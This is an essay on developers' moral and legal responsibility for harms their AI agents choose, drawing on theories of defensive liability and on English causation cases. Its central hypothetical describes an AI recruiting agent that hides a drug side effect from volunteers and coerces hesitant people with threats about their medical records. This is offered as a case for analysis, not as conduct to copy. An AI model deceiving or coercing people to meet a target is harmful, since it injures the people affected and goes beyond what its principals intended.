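# Creators' responsibility for harms caused through an AI system's own agency

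## What it means to be responsible for harm that another agent chooses

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses its own means. When an agent harms someone by a means that nobody ordered, it is unclear whether its developer, the organisation that trained it, is responsible for the harm. This is a problem for both law and moral philosophy, and most of it is older than AI. Judges have long decided cases about people who supply a weapon, keep a dangerous animal or bring up a violent child, and philosophers have a developed theory of who should bear the burden of stopping a threat.

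Suppose a drug company rents an AI agent from its developer and asks it to find two hundred volunteers for a clinical trial by June. Honest invitations bring in forty. The agent then leaves a known side effect out of its letters and warns people who hesitate that their employers might learn about their medical history. The trial fills, and several volunteers fall ill. An essay in Noema discusses a similar case, in which a drug company's system used deceit and coercion that neither its users nor its creators intended.

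### Cause, responsibility, blame and cost

Four claims about the developer are easy to confuse: that it caused the harm, that it is morally responsible for it, that it is culpable, and that it is liable to bear costs because of it.

Causation is the easiest of these to establish. Without the developer's work there would have been no agent and no letters, but the same is true of the work of the firm that supplied the electricity. A person can even be the immediate cause of a death without having done anything. Jeff McMahan's *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005) discusses an example of Judith Jarvis Thomson's in which a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff towards someone who is lying below and cannot move. The falling man is about to kill that person but is not responsible for doing so.

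Someone is morally responsible for a threat when their own choices and what they could foresee connect them to it in a way that makes it fair to hold them to account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most analyses share: a causal link to the outcome, usually with some control over it; knowledge of the possible consequences and the ability to consider them; and the freedom to choose. Nobody forced the developer to release its agent, so the third condition is easily met. The first two are harder to meet because the agent composed the letters and the developer never saw them.

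Culpability is blameworthiness, and it requires wrongdoing without an excuse. A developer that hid bad test results before release is culpable. If a developer tested carefully and had bad luck, it may still be responsible for the harm, but it is not culpable.

Liability is about who bears a loss. In law it is usually a duty to pay. In the ethics of defence, a person is liable to a harm if the harm will avert an unjust threat and their responsibility for that threat has lost them the right not to suffer it. Being liable to a harm differs from deserving it. McMahan's *Proportionate Defense* describes a driver whose mobile phone distracts her for a moment. If only killing her will save the pedestrian in front of her car, she is liable to be killed, but she does not deserve it. Unlike liability, desert can be a reason to harm someone even when the harm does no good to anybody else.

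### How liability to defensive harm works

*Duty and Liability* (Tadros, 2012) lists McMahan's conditions for defensive killing: the person killed is responsible for creating a threat that would wrongfully harm someone, and killing that person is necessary to avert the threat and is a proportionate response. McMahan writes mostly about killing, but he expects much of the argument to apply to lesser harms, and most disputes about developers involve lesser harms.

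A threat is unjust when the harm would fall on someone who is not liable to it and has not consented to it. The threat to the volunteers in the drug trial is unjust because they are not liable to the harm, and they did not consent to it, since they signed the forms without knowing about the side effect.

Whether a defensive act is necessary depends on how it compares with the other ways of averting the same harm. McMahan imagines an attacker with a meat cleaver whose intended victim has only a flamethrower, and in that case the attacker is liable to be killed. If the victim also has a pistol and good aim, the attacker is liable only to be shot in the leg, although nothing about him has changed. Similarly, in the trial, closing down the developer's whole service is unnecessary if cutting off the agent's e-mail would stop the letters.

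Proportionality also requires comparing self-defense with doing nothing. If killing is the only way to prevent a vicious pinch, one has to put up with the pinch. McMahan divides the requirement in two. Narrow proportionality limits the harm that liable people have to bear, based on how much harm they threaten and how responsible they are for it. Wide proportionality covers harm to everyone else. If a hospital ran on the same model as the recruiting agent, shutting the model down would hurt patients who have nothing to do with the trial, and only a substantially greater good could justify that.

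The consequences for a responsible developer could range from paying compensation to being restrained or subjected to force. According to an article in Lawfare, developers of the most advanced models already owe a duty of reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, and may have to pay damages if their negligence leads to physical harm or property damage. Restraint would include an order to suspend a service or withdraw a model. Force could mean seizing machines or, in the philosophers' examples, killing. A developer might well be responsible enough to have to pay for the volunteers' treatment without being nearly responsible enough to justify violence against its staff.

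It also matters whether someone is harmed because they are liable or because harming them is the lesser evil. Bowen and Goodrich, in *In defense of no one*, explain the difference in terms of compensation. Harming a liable person, within the limits, does not wrong them, so they are owed no compensation. Someone harmed as the lesser evil keeps their right not to be harmed and can claim compensation. If a regulator suspends the developer's service for a week to stop the letters, the developer can claim its lost revenue from the regulator only if it was not liable.

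### Responsibility without blame

McMahan argues that people can be liable without being blameworthy, which the culpability account denies. His central example is a conscientious driver who maintains his car and drives carefully. Through freak circumstances the car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up. The driver has done nothing blameworthy, but McMahan holds that he is liable because he chose to set a heavy machine in motion for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others. One of the two has to die and they cannot share the harm, so in fairness it should fall on the driver, who imposed the risk. McMahan admits that this is a slight moral difference between them, but he thinks it is enough to make the driver liable.

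On this responsibility account, liability comes in degrees and increases with blame. The least liable are those whom Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls minimally responsible threateners. They include people who act wrongly under duress and people who reasonably but mistakenly believe that a risky activity will do no wrongful harm. A careful but unlucky developer would belong to the second group.

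Good purposes do not remove liability. An ambulance driver whose vehicle goes out of control is liable, like the motorist, because reaching the accident would not justify knowingly killing a pedestrian. For McMahan, a justification that holds on the full facts does remove liability, as when a pilot in a just war bombs a military target and kills some civilians as a proportionate side effect. On this reasoning, the developer could not escape liability by citing the general medical value of its agent. It would have to show that deceiving these volunteers was justified.

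The verdict on the driver is contentious, and McMahan himself says most people have only weak or doubtful intuitions about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) collects the objections. Seth Lazar argues that the pedestrian could also foresee the danger of walking beside a road, so it is unclear why the driver should bear all of the harm. Jonathan Quong argues that careful driving benefits everyone so much that nobody has a right to have others refrain from it, so the driver keeps his own rights. Quong's argument would protect a developer only if releasing agents at this level of risk had the same standing as careful driving, which is a large assumption about a new technology.

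Tadros, by contrast, objects that McMahan's responsibility condition is too restrictive. Some philosophers hold, for instance, that a bystander who refuses an easy rescue becomes liable to bear a larger burden for the victim's sake. If they are right, a developer that learned of the letters and could have stopped them with one command would be liable for standing by, even if releasing the system had been blameless.

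### Minimal agency and moral agency

These arguments all concern human beings, and a program may choose in a much weaker sense than a human recruiter does. An agent has minimal agency if it can pursue goals and select means without step-by-step instruction, and moral agency if it can recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for what it does. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between agency as AI capabilities researchers understand it and the agency that law and philosophy associate with persons. It adds that systems with only the first kind are more dangerous, because they are less likely to come to behave morally on their own.

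The recruiting agent has minimal agency by construction, but whether any AI system has moral agency is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, in a 2023 revision, that most philosophers would not call the computers of that time moral agents if the term implied that they could be held responsible. Later systems pursue longer and more complicated goals, which increases their minimal agency but does not settle whether they have moral agency.

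Whether an AI agent is morally responsible for what it does affects who can be blamed for the harm. McMahan writes that a charging tiger can harm someone but cannot wrong anyone, because wronging requires moral responsibility. If the recruiting agent lacks moral responsibility, as the tiger does, then either a human wronged the volunteers or nobody did. If it is a moral agent, it could also be to blame, and the developer may be less responsible.

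### Three positions

Intervening agency occurs when a person creates another agent, or supplies it with the means to do harm, and that agent's own choice then leads to harm. It might affect the creator's responsibility in three ways.

One view is that the AI's choice ends its creators' responsibility for the harm. Some writers on war hold a similar view, that only people who pose a threat directly are liable to defensive force, or at least to lethal force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which Annabel makes arrows, Annika dips them in poison and Andy shoots them. The two helpers seem no less liable than Andy, so defenders of the view add an exception for people who work together. That exception would not obviously apply to a developer whose AI agent did something the developer never wanted.

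Another view is that the AI's choice reduces the creator's responsibility without ending it. Its defenders need to say what aspect of the creator's role is reduced. It may not be the causal contribution. In *Introduction*, a preface to a symposium on war and causation, Frowe and Renzo report Carolina Sartorio's argument that nothing can be "more of a cause" than something else in a sense that bears on responsibility. Helen Beebee and Alex Kaiserman reply in the same symposium that causes can contribute to different degrees, though they doubt that these differences reliably protect anyone from defensive harm.

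The remaining view is that the AI's choice does not in itself affect the creator's responsibility. The choice may be a sign that the creator could not foresee the harm or had little control over it, and those facts do affect responsibility. Hosein and Frowe, philosophers of defensive harm, disagree about whether to accept this view for people who supply killers with the means to kill.

In the experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held developers causally responsible even when they judged the AI to be the main cause. Adding a developer to the scenario lowered their ratings of the human user and left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. Ordinary opinion might be wrong, but a theory that ends the developer's responsibility at the AI's choice has to explain why.

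### Four questions for every case

A creator's responsibility depends partly on what it could foresee. McMahan describes a man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb. If the man presses "send", he will kill someone, freely and with his own hand, but he is not responsible because making a call, unlike driving, is not the kind of act that carries a risk to others. Harm is foreseeable in this sense if a reasonable person in the creator's position could have expected harm of that kind. The harm can be foreseeable even if the developer never imagined threats about medical records, as long as it could have expected an agent under pressure to meet a target to start lying.

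The agent that comes between a creator and a harm may be an animal, a child, a competent adult or a machine. The more fully that agent could recognise moral reasons and act on them, the stronger the case that the harm was its own doing.

A creator's responsibility for harm that another agent chooses may depend on how far the creator shaped and controlled that agent. McMahan compares a murderer's mother with an official whose sophistical legal arguments make torture possible. He finds the mother not responsible, since bringing a child into existence does not cause the child's later acts in the right way. He finds the official responsible "to a significant degree", since his work is part of what makes the torturer act. If he is right, someone can be responsible for harm that another agent chooses, though McMahan leaves open which causal connections make them responsible. A developer does more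 than bring its agent into existence. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), developers who design an agent's values and attitudes to risk are responsible for designing them so that users do not face unreasonable risks of harm. Yet training is a looser influence than an order, and the deceitful letters were not part of anyone's design.

Liability is partly comparative. When two people share responsibility for a harm that must fall wholly on one of them, McMahan assigns it to the one with the greater share. Applied to an AI system, that rule could move the whole cost from the developer to something with no money and no standing in court. Switching off the recruiting agent would stop the letters but would not pay for anyone's treatment. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of AI agents, finds that people around an agent often treat its owner as the responsible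 party, while the agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to that owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become too diffuse to be effective. Some philosophers go further and describe a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to owe an answer for a harm although nobody meets the conditions for being responsible.

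## Lending a gun to a killer and passing logs to a fire

The philosophers Adam Hosein and Helen Frowe disagree about whether civilians who help their country fight an unjust war are liable to defensive killing. An army cannot attack without people to design its bombs and make its ammunition, but these people are indirect contributors, meaning that their acts lead to harm only if somebody else acts later. Frowe argues that many of them are liable. Hosein argues that most are exempt, because politicians, officers and soldiers must all make their own choices before a civilian's work kills anybody. If he is right, a developer might also be less responsible for harm that its AI agent chooses to do.

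Frowe confines the dispute to people who supply the means of doing harm. Suppose a designer draws up a bomb, a factory worker builds it and a British airman drops it on a German factory. A German airman then bombs a British factory in revenge. The designer and the worker supplied the British airman's weapon, but the British airman gave the German airman only a motive, and Frowe treats that kind of provocation as a separate problem. An AI developer resembles the designer but also makes the agent that uses the weapon.

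### Responsibility and distance from the harm

In 2019 Hosein proposed a principle called Weak Intervening Agency, on which people are less responsible for a harm the further they are from it in the chain of causes, and this affects what they are liable to. Distance depends on how many people have to act between the contributor and the harm. The strength of their agency also matters, so a soldier who fights willingly reduces the arms maker's responsibility more than one forced to fight at gunpoint. Contributors who are far enough from the harm are not responsible enough to be liable to be killed in self-defence, but Frowe takes Hosein to mean that they could still be liable to smaller harms.

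The principle is weak because it has to accommodate two of Frowe's earlier cases. In Gun, a man tells his friend that he is going to kill someone but has lost his gun, and he nags the friend until the friend lends him one. Frowe thinks the victim may kill the friend if that is the only way to survive. In Coercion, which comes from Cheyney Ryan, a Nazi orders a mayor to shoot a citizen and threatens to shoot a larger number of people if the mayor refuses, though too few to justify killing the citizen. Frowe thinks the citizen may kill the Nazi if nothing else will save him, even though the mayor would fire the shot.

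Hosein accepts both verdicts. The friend is only one step from the killing, which does not reduce his responsibility enough to protect him. The Nazi is also one step away, but the threat has so compromised the mayor's agency that there is hardly any intervening agency.

That explanation of Coercion does not cover a paid killer. Christie, in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, discusses Victor Tadros's example in which Veronica writes to tell a hit man to shoot Dan. The hit man is under no threat and could throw the letter away, yet Veronica seems no less liable than the Nazi. Hosein could answer that she, like the friend, is only one step from the killing, but then his explanation would depend almost entirely on the number of steps rather than the strength of the intervener's agency.

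Frowe points out that the principle must also apply before anyone intervenes. A woman might make roadside bombs for a militia to plant. If her responsibility fell only when the militia acted, she would be fully responsible while making the bombs and less responsible once the militia had planted them, which is absurd. Hosein therefore has to say that the mere need for later choices reduces her responsibility from the start. On this view, an AI developer's responsibility would already be lower on the day of release, because any harm would still depend on the agent's choices.

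### A line and a circle

Frowe's main argument against Hosein compares two ways of burning down a house. In Fuel, ten people find a tiny fire in a house and decide to make it a big one. They stand in a line and pass logs from J at the back to A at the front, who throws them on the fire. All ten know that the owner is trapped inside and will die if the fire grows large enough. She can save herself only by killing one of them, and killing any one would work. Circle is the same except that the ten stand around the fire and each throws logs on it directly.

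Under Hosein's principle, A is the most responsible person in the line and J the least. Frowe finds it implausible that the owner has a special reason to kill A, or that she may kill B or C but not H or I. In the circle nobody is behind anyone else, so Hosein has to treat all ten alike. Frowe concludes that the principle is false, because what the owner may do to J cannot depend on whether the group chose to stand in a line or a circle.

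Hosein could reply that J is a little less responsible in the line but still responsible enough for the owner to kill him, so the two cases differ in responsibility but not in liability. Frowe answers that nine intervening people would then be too few to protect anyone from liability, and many civilians have fewer than nine people between their work and a killing. This answer works against a general immunity for civilians, but it is less effective against the bare claim that J is slightly less responsible than A, because there Frowe relies on her intuition that the two are equally responsible. Even a slight difference could matter in disputes about compensation, since McMahan assigns a harm that two people cannot share to whichever of them is more responsible.

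It is also unclear how to measure distance. In *Causal Contribution in War*, Beebee and Kaiserman (2020) describe a man who lights the fuse of a bomb under someone's house. In one version, the fuse burns very slowly and the bomb goes off days later. In the other, the fuse fizzles out, but seconds later lightning strikes the bomb and sets it off. The man seems to contribute less to the death in the lightning case, although the bomb goes off much sooner. Counting the events in between does not help, because one can divide the burning of a fuse into any number of events.

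They propose a measure based on probability. Suppose that several causes together bring about an effect. The contribution of one cause is the probability of the effect given that cause and the background conditions, divided by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all the causes:

$$\text{contribution of } X_i = \frac{P(y \mid x_i \,\&\, b)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} P(y \mid x_j \,\&\, b)}$$

Here *y* means that the effect occurs, *x* means that a given cause occurs, and *b* is the background. If a driver's drunkenness made a crash 90% likely and a rainstorm made it 20% likely, the drunkenness contributed 0.9 / 1.1, or about 0.82, and the rain about 0.18. The formula does not include the number of steps between cause and effect.

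There is a reason to doubt that people who contribute more to a harm are liable to more, a claim Beebee and Kaiserman do not make. On their measure, a contribution is smaller when others were ready to step in. A worker who tightens a screw on a tank contributes little if any one of a hundred others would have done it, but a lot if nobody else could. A developer could then argue that it contributed little to a harm because the customer would otherwise have rented a rival's agent that behaves equally badly, which is a poor reason to pay the victims less.

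### Control and joint action

Adil Haque gives a different argument for protecting indirect contributors. He claims that someone who breaches a duty is liable to no more harm than they should have accepted to avoid breaching it. People should accept death rather than kill an innocent person, but Haque thinks they need not accept death rather than do something that merely helps another person to kill. He concludes that an indirect contributor cannot become liable to lethal force. Frowe rejects both steps of this argument.

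Haque makes two exceptions. One is for people who control the direct attacker, as the Nazi controls the mayor and commanders control their troops. The other is for people who carry out a harm jointly. Someone who drives the van to an ambush is liable even if he never fires a shot, because he plays an integral part in a coordinated operation. Hosein could adopt this second exception, which would explain why all ten people in the line are liable.

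David Rodin holds a similar view. His *Justifying Harm* (2011) gives a general account of when harming someone is justified by their liability or as the lesser evil. Kelly, in *The Dissipation of Liability*, quotes Rodin's example of a cutler whose knife a third party uses to threaten somebody's life. Rodin expects most people to say that the victim may not kill the cutler, even if nothing else would stop the attack. When several people share responsibility for a threat, he thinks the victim should normally target the one whose action is closest to the harm. He makes an exception for groups with a strong shared intention, such as a criminal conspiracy or a military chain of command.

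Frowe tests these exceptions with a case called Informant. Albert realises that his neighbours are hiding Beth, a Jew, in their attic. He plans to tell the Nazi authorities, who will send her to a concentration camp, where she will be killed. Beth can stop him only by killing him. Albert has no control over the officials and will take no part in the raid. Many people will have to act after him, from the desk officer who takes down his report to the men who put Beth on a train. Frowe finds it deeply implausible that Beth is not permitted to kill him. She thinks the same would hold after he had informed, if killing him then would let Beth escape.

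Given this case, Haque and Rodin must either admit that people outside the joint action are sometimes liable or count Albert as part of it because he knowingly played his role. But if supplying information is enough to make him a participant, supplying weapons should be enough too, and the civilians Haque and Rodin wanted to protect would lose their protection.

Kelly offers another defence of civilian immunity. By putting on uniforms, Kelly argues, soldiers volunteer to bear the liability for everyone behind them, and a society can agree to this just as it agrees on the value of banknotes. Frowe had already objected that it would be odd if the people who pose a threat could settle among themselves whom their victim may harm. Her objection would also apply to a contract between a developer and its customer that makes the customer answer for whatever the agent does. The two companies can settle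 who reimburses whom, but the participants in the drug trial never signed the contract, so it is hard to see how it could cancel their claim against the developer.

### Foreseeability and necessity

If another person's choice does not reduce responsibility, we need to explain why it so often seems to. One of Frowe's explanations is that people assume contributors far back in the chain do not know, or cannot easily predict, what they are contributing to. A Walmart assistant who sells a gun that someone eventually uses in a robbery seems much less responsible than a person who lends the robber the same gun for that robbery, but the assistant also knows much less about what will happen.

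A long chain can greatly reduce the chance that a log reaches the fire. For one of J's logs to get there, nine other people have to act. If each independently acts with a probability of 0.9, the log arrives with a probability of 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If each acts with a probability of 0.5, the chance falls to about 0.2%, or one in five hundred. J is then in a very different position from A, who only has to let go of the log.

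These figures hold only if the nine people decide independently and might well refuse. In Fuel they are all committed to the plan, so J can be nearly as confident as A. Frowe doubts that longer chains are generally less likely to end in harm, and extra people can make an outcome more likely. In Frowe's example, four relay runners are more likely to get a baton to the finishing line than one runner who has to cover the whole distance. Suppose a lone runner would finish 20% of the time, while each member of a team completes her leg 95% of the time. The team would succeed about 81% of the time, even with three more agents in the chain.

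*Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward 2016) gives a case in which the person who starts a chain of events can create more risk than the person who acts last. The first person's act has a 95% chance of leading a reckless man to act and a 5% chance of leading a more cautious man to act instead. Harm follows 95% of the time if the reckless man acts and 5% of the time if the cautious man does. The first person has created a 90.25% risk through the reckless man and a 0.25% risk through the cautious one, or 90.5% in all. If the cautious man is the one who acts, his own choice adds only a 5% risk, although he is closer to the harm.

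Frowe's other explanation is that force against somebody early in a chain is often unnecessary. The police may arrest the militia before it plants the roadside bombs, so killing the bomb maker in her workshop could turn out to be unnecessary. But the same would be true if she worked alone and had to drive for several days to plant them, since she might change her mind or her car might break down. The reason for waiting is that the harm is still uncertain, whether or not anybody else has to act. That uncertainty limits what others may do to her but doesn't affect how responsible she is.

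### The person upstream as a victim

Bazargan-Forward asks whether intervening makes the later agent's conduct worse, and leaves open whether it makes the earlier agent's conduct less bad. In one of his cases, a construction company employee carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. If the vandal escapes, the owners can demand compensation from the employee. He owes it only because the vandal chose to take the bulldozer. He had no comparable power over her, since he gave her an opportunity and she decided whether to use it.

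Bazargan-Forward concludes that the vandal wrongs both the owners and the employee. She wrongs the employee by using his mistake for a purpose he rejects and so making him answerable for the damage. Other things being equal, she is therefore liable to more than he is. Suppose the only way to stop her is to break her wrist, and the property damage alone would not justify that. Stopping her would also prevent the wrong to the employee, which could be enough to make the injury proportionate.

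The vandal has wronged the employee, but that does not reduce what the employee owes the owners. Bazargan-Forward compares him with an employee who forgets to lock a bulldozer's parking brake when gale-force winds are forecast. The wind then pushes the bulldozer into somebody's property. In both cases, whether the mistake leads to damage depends on something that happens afterwards. But the wind wrongs nobody, so only the employee who left the keys has a complaint against someone else.

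Sometimes the upstream person is in no position to complain. Bazargan-Forward imagines a man who gets rid of his gun collection by throwing it out of his car window in a high-crime neighborhood. If a criminal uses one of the guns to commit murder, the murderer has technically wronged the man too, but it would be grossly hypocritical of him to say so.

### What Frowe's contributors know

Everyone in Frowe's four main cases knows what will happen. The friend has heard that the gun is for a killing, the ten people know that the owner is in the house, and Albert knows what the authorities will do to Beth. Most of them also want the harm or something close to it. Frowe doubts that the odds matter when someone intends a death. Her example is a man who takes one of the six bullets out of his revolver because the gun is heavy, and then shoots his victim dead. He is fully as responsible for the death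 as he would have been with all six bullets, even though removing one made him slightly less likely to kill.

Suppose the ten people searched the house and reasonably believe it is empty. It still does not matter whether they stand in a line or a circle, so Frowe's objection to Hosein holds. But it is much less clear that the owner may kill any of them, and people who disagree about McMahan's careful driver would probably disagree here too. Frowe's cases are therefore good evidence that position in a chain does not matter in itself, but much weaker evidence that a contributor who expects no harm is liable to anything serious.

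Kelly quotes another of Frowe's cases, which is closer to an AI developer's situation. A government minister fraudulently mismanages the prison budget, knowing that this will endanger the public. The cuts lead to the release of a criminal, who attacks someone. The minister did not want the attack and did not know who the victim would be, yet Frowe uses the case to show that the person closest to the harm is not always the one most responsible for it. A developer that hid alarming test results to release its agent would be in much the same position. A developer that tested honestly and found nothing alarming would not, because much of the minister's responsibility comes from his fraud and his knowledge of the danger.

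The two bulldozers are a fairer test of whether intervening agency matters when nobody earlier in the causal chain intends or expects harm. Suppose the risk of damage was one in ten in each case and the two employees were equally careless. If someone else's free choice reduced responsibility, the man who left the keys would owe less for a broken wall than the man who forgot the brake. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish, whom Bazargan-Forward quotes, thinks people judge recklessness about another person's behaviour differently from recklessness about nature, but he admits that the source of this attitude is "a bit mysterious".

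One possible source is that people are entitled to rely on each other to behave decently, but can't rely on the wind to do no harm. This might excuse the employee in a quiet village, but not if vandals had taken bulldozers from the same street twice that month, because he could no longer reasonably rely on the keys being safe. So reliance on other people seems to matter because it affects what the employee should have expected, which supports Frowe. The courts have their own tests for when a later choice breaks the chain of causation, and they do not always follow this reasoning.

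### An AI agent in the middle

The developer in the drug trial neither wanted nor expected its agent's deceitful letters. The rival theories differ on the developer's position, partly because they were written to cover human interveners.

Hosein's principle depends on what makes an agent's intervention strong. In his discussion of soldiers, strength seems to depend on how responsible the soldiers are for their actions. An AI agent that cannot recognise moral reasons is less responsible than the mayor in Coercion, so its choice would hardly reduce the developer's responsibility. The drug company's choices would reduce it more, since people there rented the agent and set the target. If strength instead meant the ability to plan and act without supervision, developers would become less responsible as they built more autonomous systems, and it would be strange to reward them for giving up control.

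Haque's exception for control raises a similar problem. A developer that can direct its agent at every step controls it much as the Nazi controls the mayor. Once the agent ignores its instructions, the developer has less control and a better claim to the exemption. But the exemption is only from lethal force, which few people would propose as a response to misleading letters. For lesser burdens, Haque's reasoning suggests asking what the developer should have given up to avoid contributing to the harm. When strangers' health is at risk, it seems quite reasonable to demand that a company delay release by a month for further tests or give up the profit from an early release.

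Rodin's exception for conspiracies does not apply because the developer and the agent had no shared intention to deceive anyone. His general rule would direct defensive action at the agent, which is sensible if the aim is to stop the letters but less helpful with the volunteers' medical bills. The rule is also for cases in which two or more persons share responsibility. If the agent is not responsible for anything, it has no share, and the nearest responsible party would be the drug company or the developer.

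For Bazargan-Forward, the developer's position depends largely on whether the agent can wrong anyone. If it cannot, it is more like the wind than the vandal, so the developer has no complaint against it and no second wrongdoer is liable to more than the developer. A careless developer would then be in the position of the man who forgot the brake. If the agent could wrong people, it would have wronged the developer as well as the volunteers, although the developer could still owe the volunteers compensation. However, Bazargan-Forward's examples all involve upstream people who did something wrong, so they do not settle what a careful developer owes.

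On Frowe's view, the agent's choice does not matter in itself, and the question is what the developer could foresee. She does not require certainty, but she does not say how likely a harm has to be. Munitions workers are an easy case for her because bullets are made to kill. A general-purpose agent is not made to deceive volunteers, so in this respect its developer is more like the assistant at the gun counter. But the assistant cannot study each customer before the sale, whereas the developer can give its agent hundreds of difficult targets and watch what it does.

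The developer also releases its agent for many tasks. If an agent has a 0.2% chance of seriously deceiving someone in a single task, the chance that it does so at least once in a thousand independent tasks is about 86%. A developer might sincerely not expect the agent to deceive these volunteers and still have good reason to expect it to deceive somebody. On Frowe's account, this would count against the developer, provided that expecting harm of the right general kind is enough. It is difficult to see why the developer should also have to foresee who the victims will be.

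This argument could make too many people liable. Frowe (2018), in *Symposium on Seth Lazar’s Sparing Civilians*, describes a dilemma that Seth Lazar posed for theories of war. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable to be killed, many civilians are liable, but if it takes a lot, many soldiers are exempt too. A low threshold for AI would include the chip maker and the company that hosts the model, along with the developer. Frowe holds that what matters is whether someone contributes, not how much, so she cannot exclude the chip maker merely because its contribution is small. She can point out that the chip maker knows far less than the developer about how the agent behaves. That distinguishes the two fairly well today, but it wouldn't if the chip maker received the developer's test results.

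Luck also makes it harder to justify holding a careful developer liable. Suppose that two laboratories run the same tests and release equally risky agents, but only one of the agents harms anybody. Most theories require a causal link to the harm, so only that agent's laboratory is liable. McMahan defends this result by comparing people who impose risks to gamblers, some of whom lose while others win. Christie replies that gamblers know what counts as losing and roughly how much they will lose, whereas people who impose risks know only that they may cause harm. The dispute is about whether causing that harm should change what others may do to them.

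Christie's example is a firing squad of six men about to execute a prisoner unjustly. Two of the rifles have real bullets and the rest have blanks, but none of the men knows which he has. The prisoner has a hidden gun, and shooting any one of the six would scare off the rest. If only those who cause a threat are liable, he must let himself die when the only man he can hit has a blank. Christie thinks this is too much to require of him and that the causal requirement should be dropped. If the same reasoning applies to compensation, the volunteers could have a claim on every laboratory that took the same risk, and a levy on all of them would be fairer than charging only the one whose risk led to harm.

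## A heroin supplier, an injured worker and the chain of causation in law

For Frowe, a later person's choice matters only if it affects what the earlier person could foresee. English judges have traditionally given such choices more weight. Under the doctrine of novus actus interveniens, a new act by someone else can break the chain of causation, ending the first person's liability for what follows. In two cases less than five months apart, the House of Lords, then the highest court for England and Wales, held that a drug user's choice to inject himself broke the chain but that a depressed man's choice to kill himself did not.

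### The heroin supplier

Simon Kennedy lived in the same hostel as Marco Bosque. On 10 September 1996 Bosque told Kennedy he wanted something to make him sleep. Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and gave him a syringe ready for injection. Bosque injected himself, gave back the empty syringe and then stopped breathing. These are the agreed facts of *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, as quoted in *Causing trouble* (2007), a blog post on the judgment.

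A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter. According to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Kennedy, Simon*, a later judgment in a similar case identified the self-injection, which was not a crime, as the act that caused death. The Commission, which can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts, referred Kennedy's case in 2004. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because it thought a jury could treat handing over the syringe and using it as a single transaction. It then asked the House of Lords when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely injects himself. According to a later judgment published by the National Archives, the Lords answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never."

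The House of Lords reasoned that the criminal law generally assumes free will and treats informed adults of sound mind as able to decide for themselves. Kennedy therefore did not cause Bosque to inject the heroin, however much he had made it easier. The judges also overruled a decision against a man who had held a belt tight around a user's arm during the injection. Hosein thinks that one intervening choice reduces responsibility only a little, but in *Kennedy* one choice removed the supplier's liability for the death entirely.

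Under this rule, a helper who does not cause a crime can still be liable as an accessory. *Causing trouble* recounts that the judges drew on an article in which Glanville Williams distinguished principals, who cause a crime, from accessories, who encourage or help. Williams argued that if instigators counted as causes, the law would not need a separate category of accessories. On this approach, the friend in Frowe's Gun case does not cause the killing, but the law can still punish him as an accessory to murder. Kennedy could not be an accessory, because Bosque committed no crime by injecting himself. That result depends on drug law, and the blog post warns that it could differ in countries where using heroin is an offence.

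### The injured worker

Thomas Corr was a maintenance man at IBC Vehicles. On 22 June 1996 a metal panel shot out of a press and hit him on the head, almost severing his right ear. He went back to work that October and soon won a promotion, but he developed severe depression. On 23 May 2002, almost six years after the accident, he jumped from the top of a multi-storey car park. His employer admitted liability for the accident but denied liability for his death.

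Corr's widow at first lost her claim over the suicide. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd* (2005), the High Court deputy judge, Nigel Baker, held that she had to show that the suicide itself was reasonably foreseeable in 1996, when Corr was a happy, ambitious family man with no psychiatric history. A psychiatrist testified that between one in ten and one in six people with severe depression kill themselves, but Baker dismissed the argument from these figures as hindsight, since nobody in 1996 knew that Corr would become depressed.

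The Court of Appeal disagreed with Baker, and in February 2008 the House of Lords dismissed the employer's appeal. The judges described the foreseeable harm more broadly. According to i-law's digest, an employer who could foresee some damage need not foresee its precise form. Some effects of severe depression might be too unusual to be foreseeable, but suicide was not.

In *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd*, Lord Bingham held that Corr's own act had not broken the chain of causation, because Corr did not make "a voluntary, informed decision". His illness, which the employer's breach of duty had caused, had impaired his capacity to make reasoned judgments about his future. Bingham did not claim that Corr was insane, but held that he was not "fully responsible" and that it was in no way unfair to make the employer pay.

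The judges differed on whether Corr's remaining responsibility should reduce the damages. Oliphant's *Corr v IBC* (2008) reports that Lord Scott would have deducted 20% and that the other four made no deduction. Civil courts can divide a loss, whereas a criminal court has to find someone guilty or not guilty. So a ruling of "never" in a manslaughter case is weak evidence that a supplier should owe nothing in compensation.

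### Why the free-choice test was made for persons

In *Kennedy* the judges relied on a principle from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, a standard study of how lawyers and ordinary people use causal ideas. Hart and Honoré wrote that the first actor normally escapes criminal responsibility after the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person", provided the second person intends to exploit the situation the first created and is not acting in concert with the first. This principle can be called the free-choice test.

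It is not obvious how much someone must know to make an informed decision. In *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026), the Court of Appeal considered Field's 2019 conviction for murdering Peter Farquhar. The prosecution alleged that Field killed him by giving him drink or a sedative, or by smothering him. Farquhar knew that he was drinking whisky and drank it voluntarily. The trial judge told the jury that this was an informed decision only if Farquhar knew that Field intended the drink to kill him. The Criminal Cases Review Commission sent the case back to the Court of Appeal over the directions on causation. The argument was about whether a person must understand only what he is taking, or also why someone is offering it.

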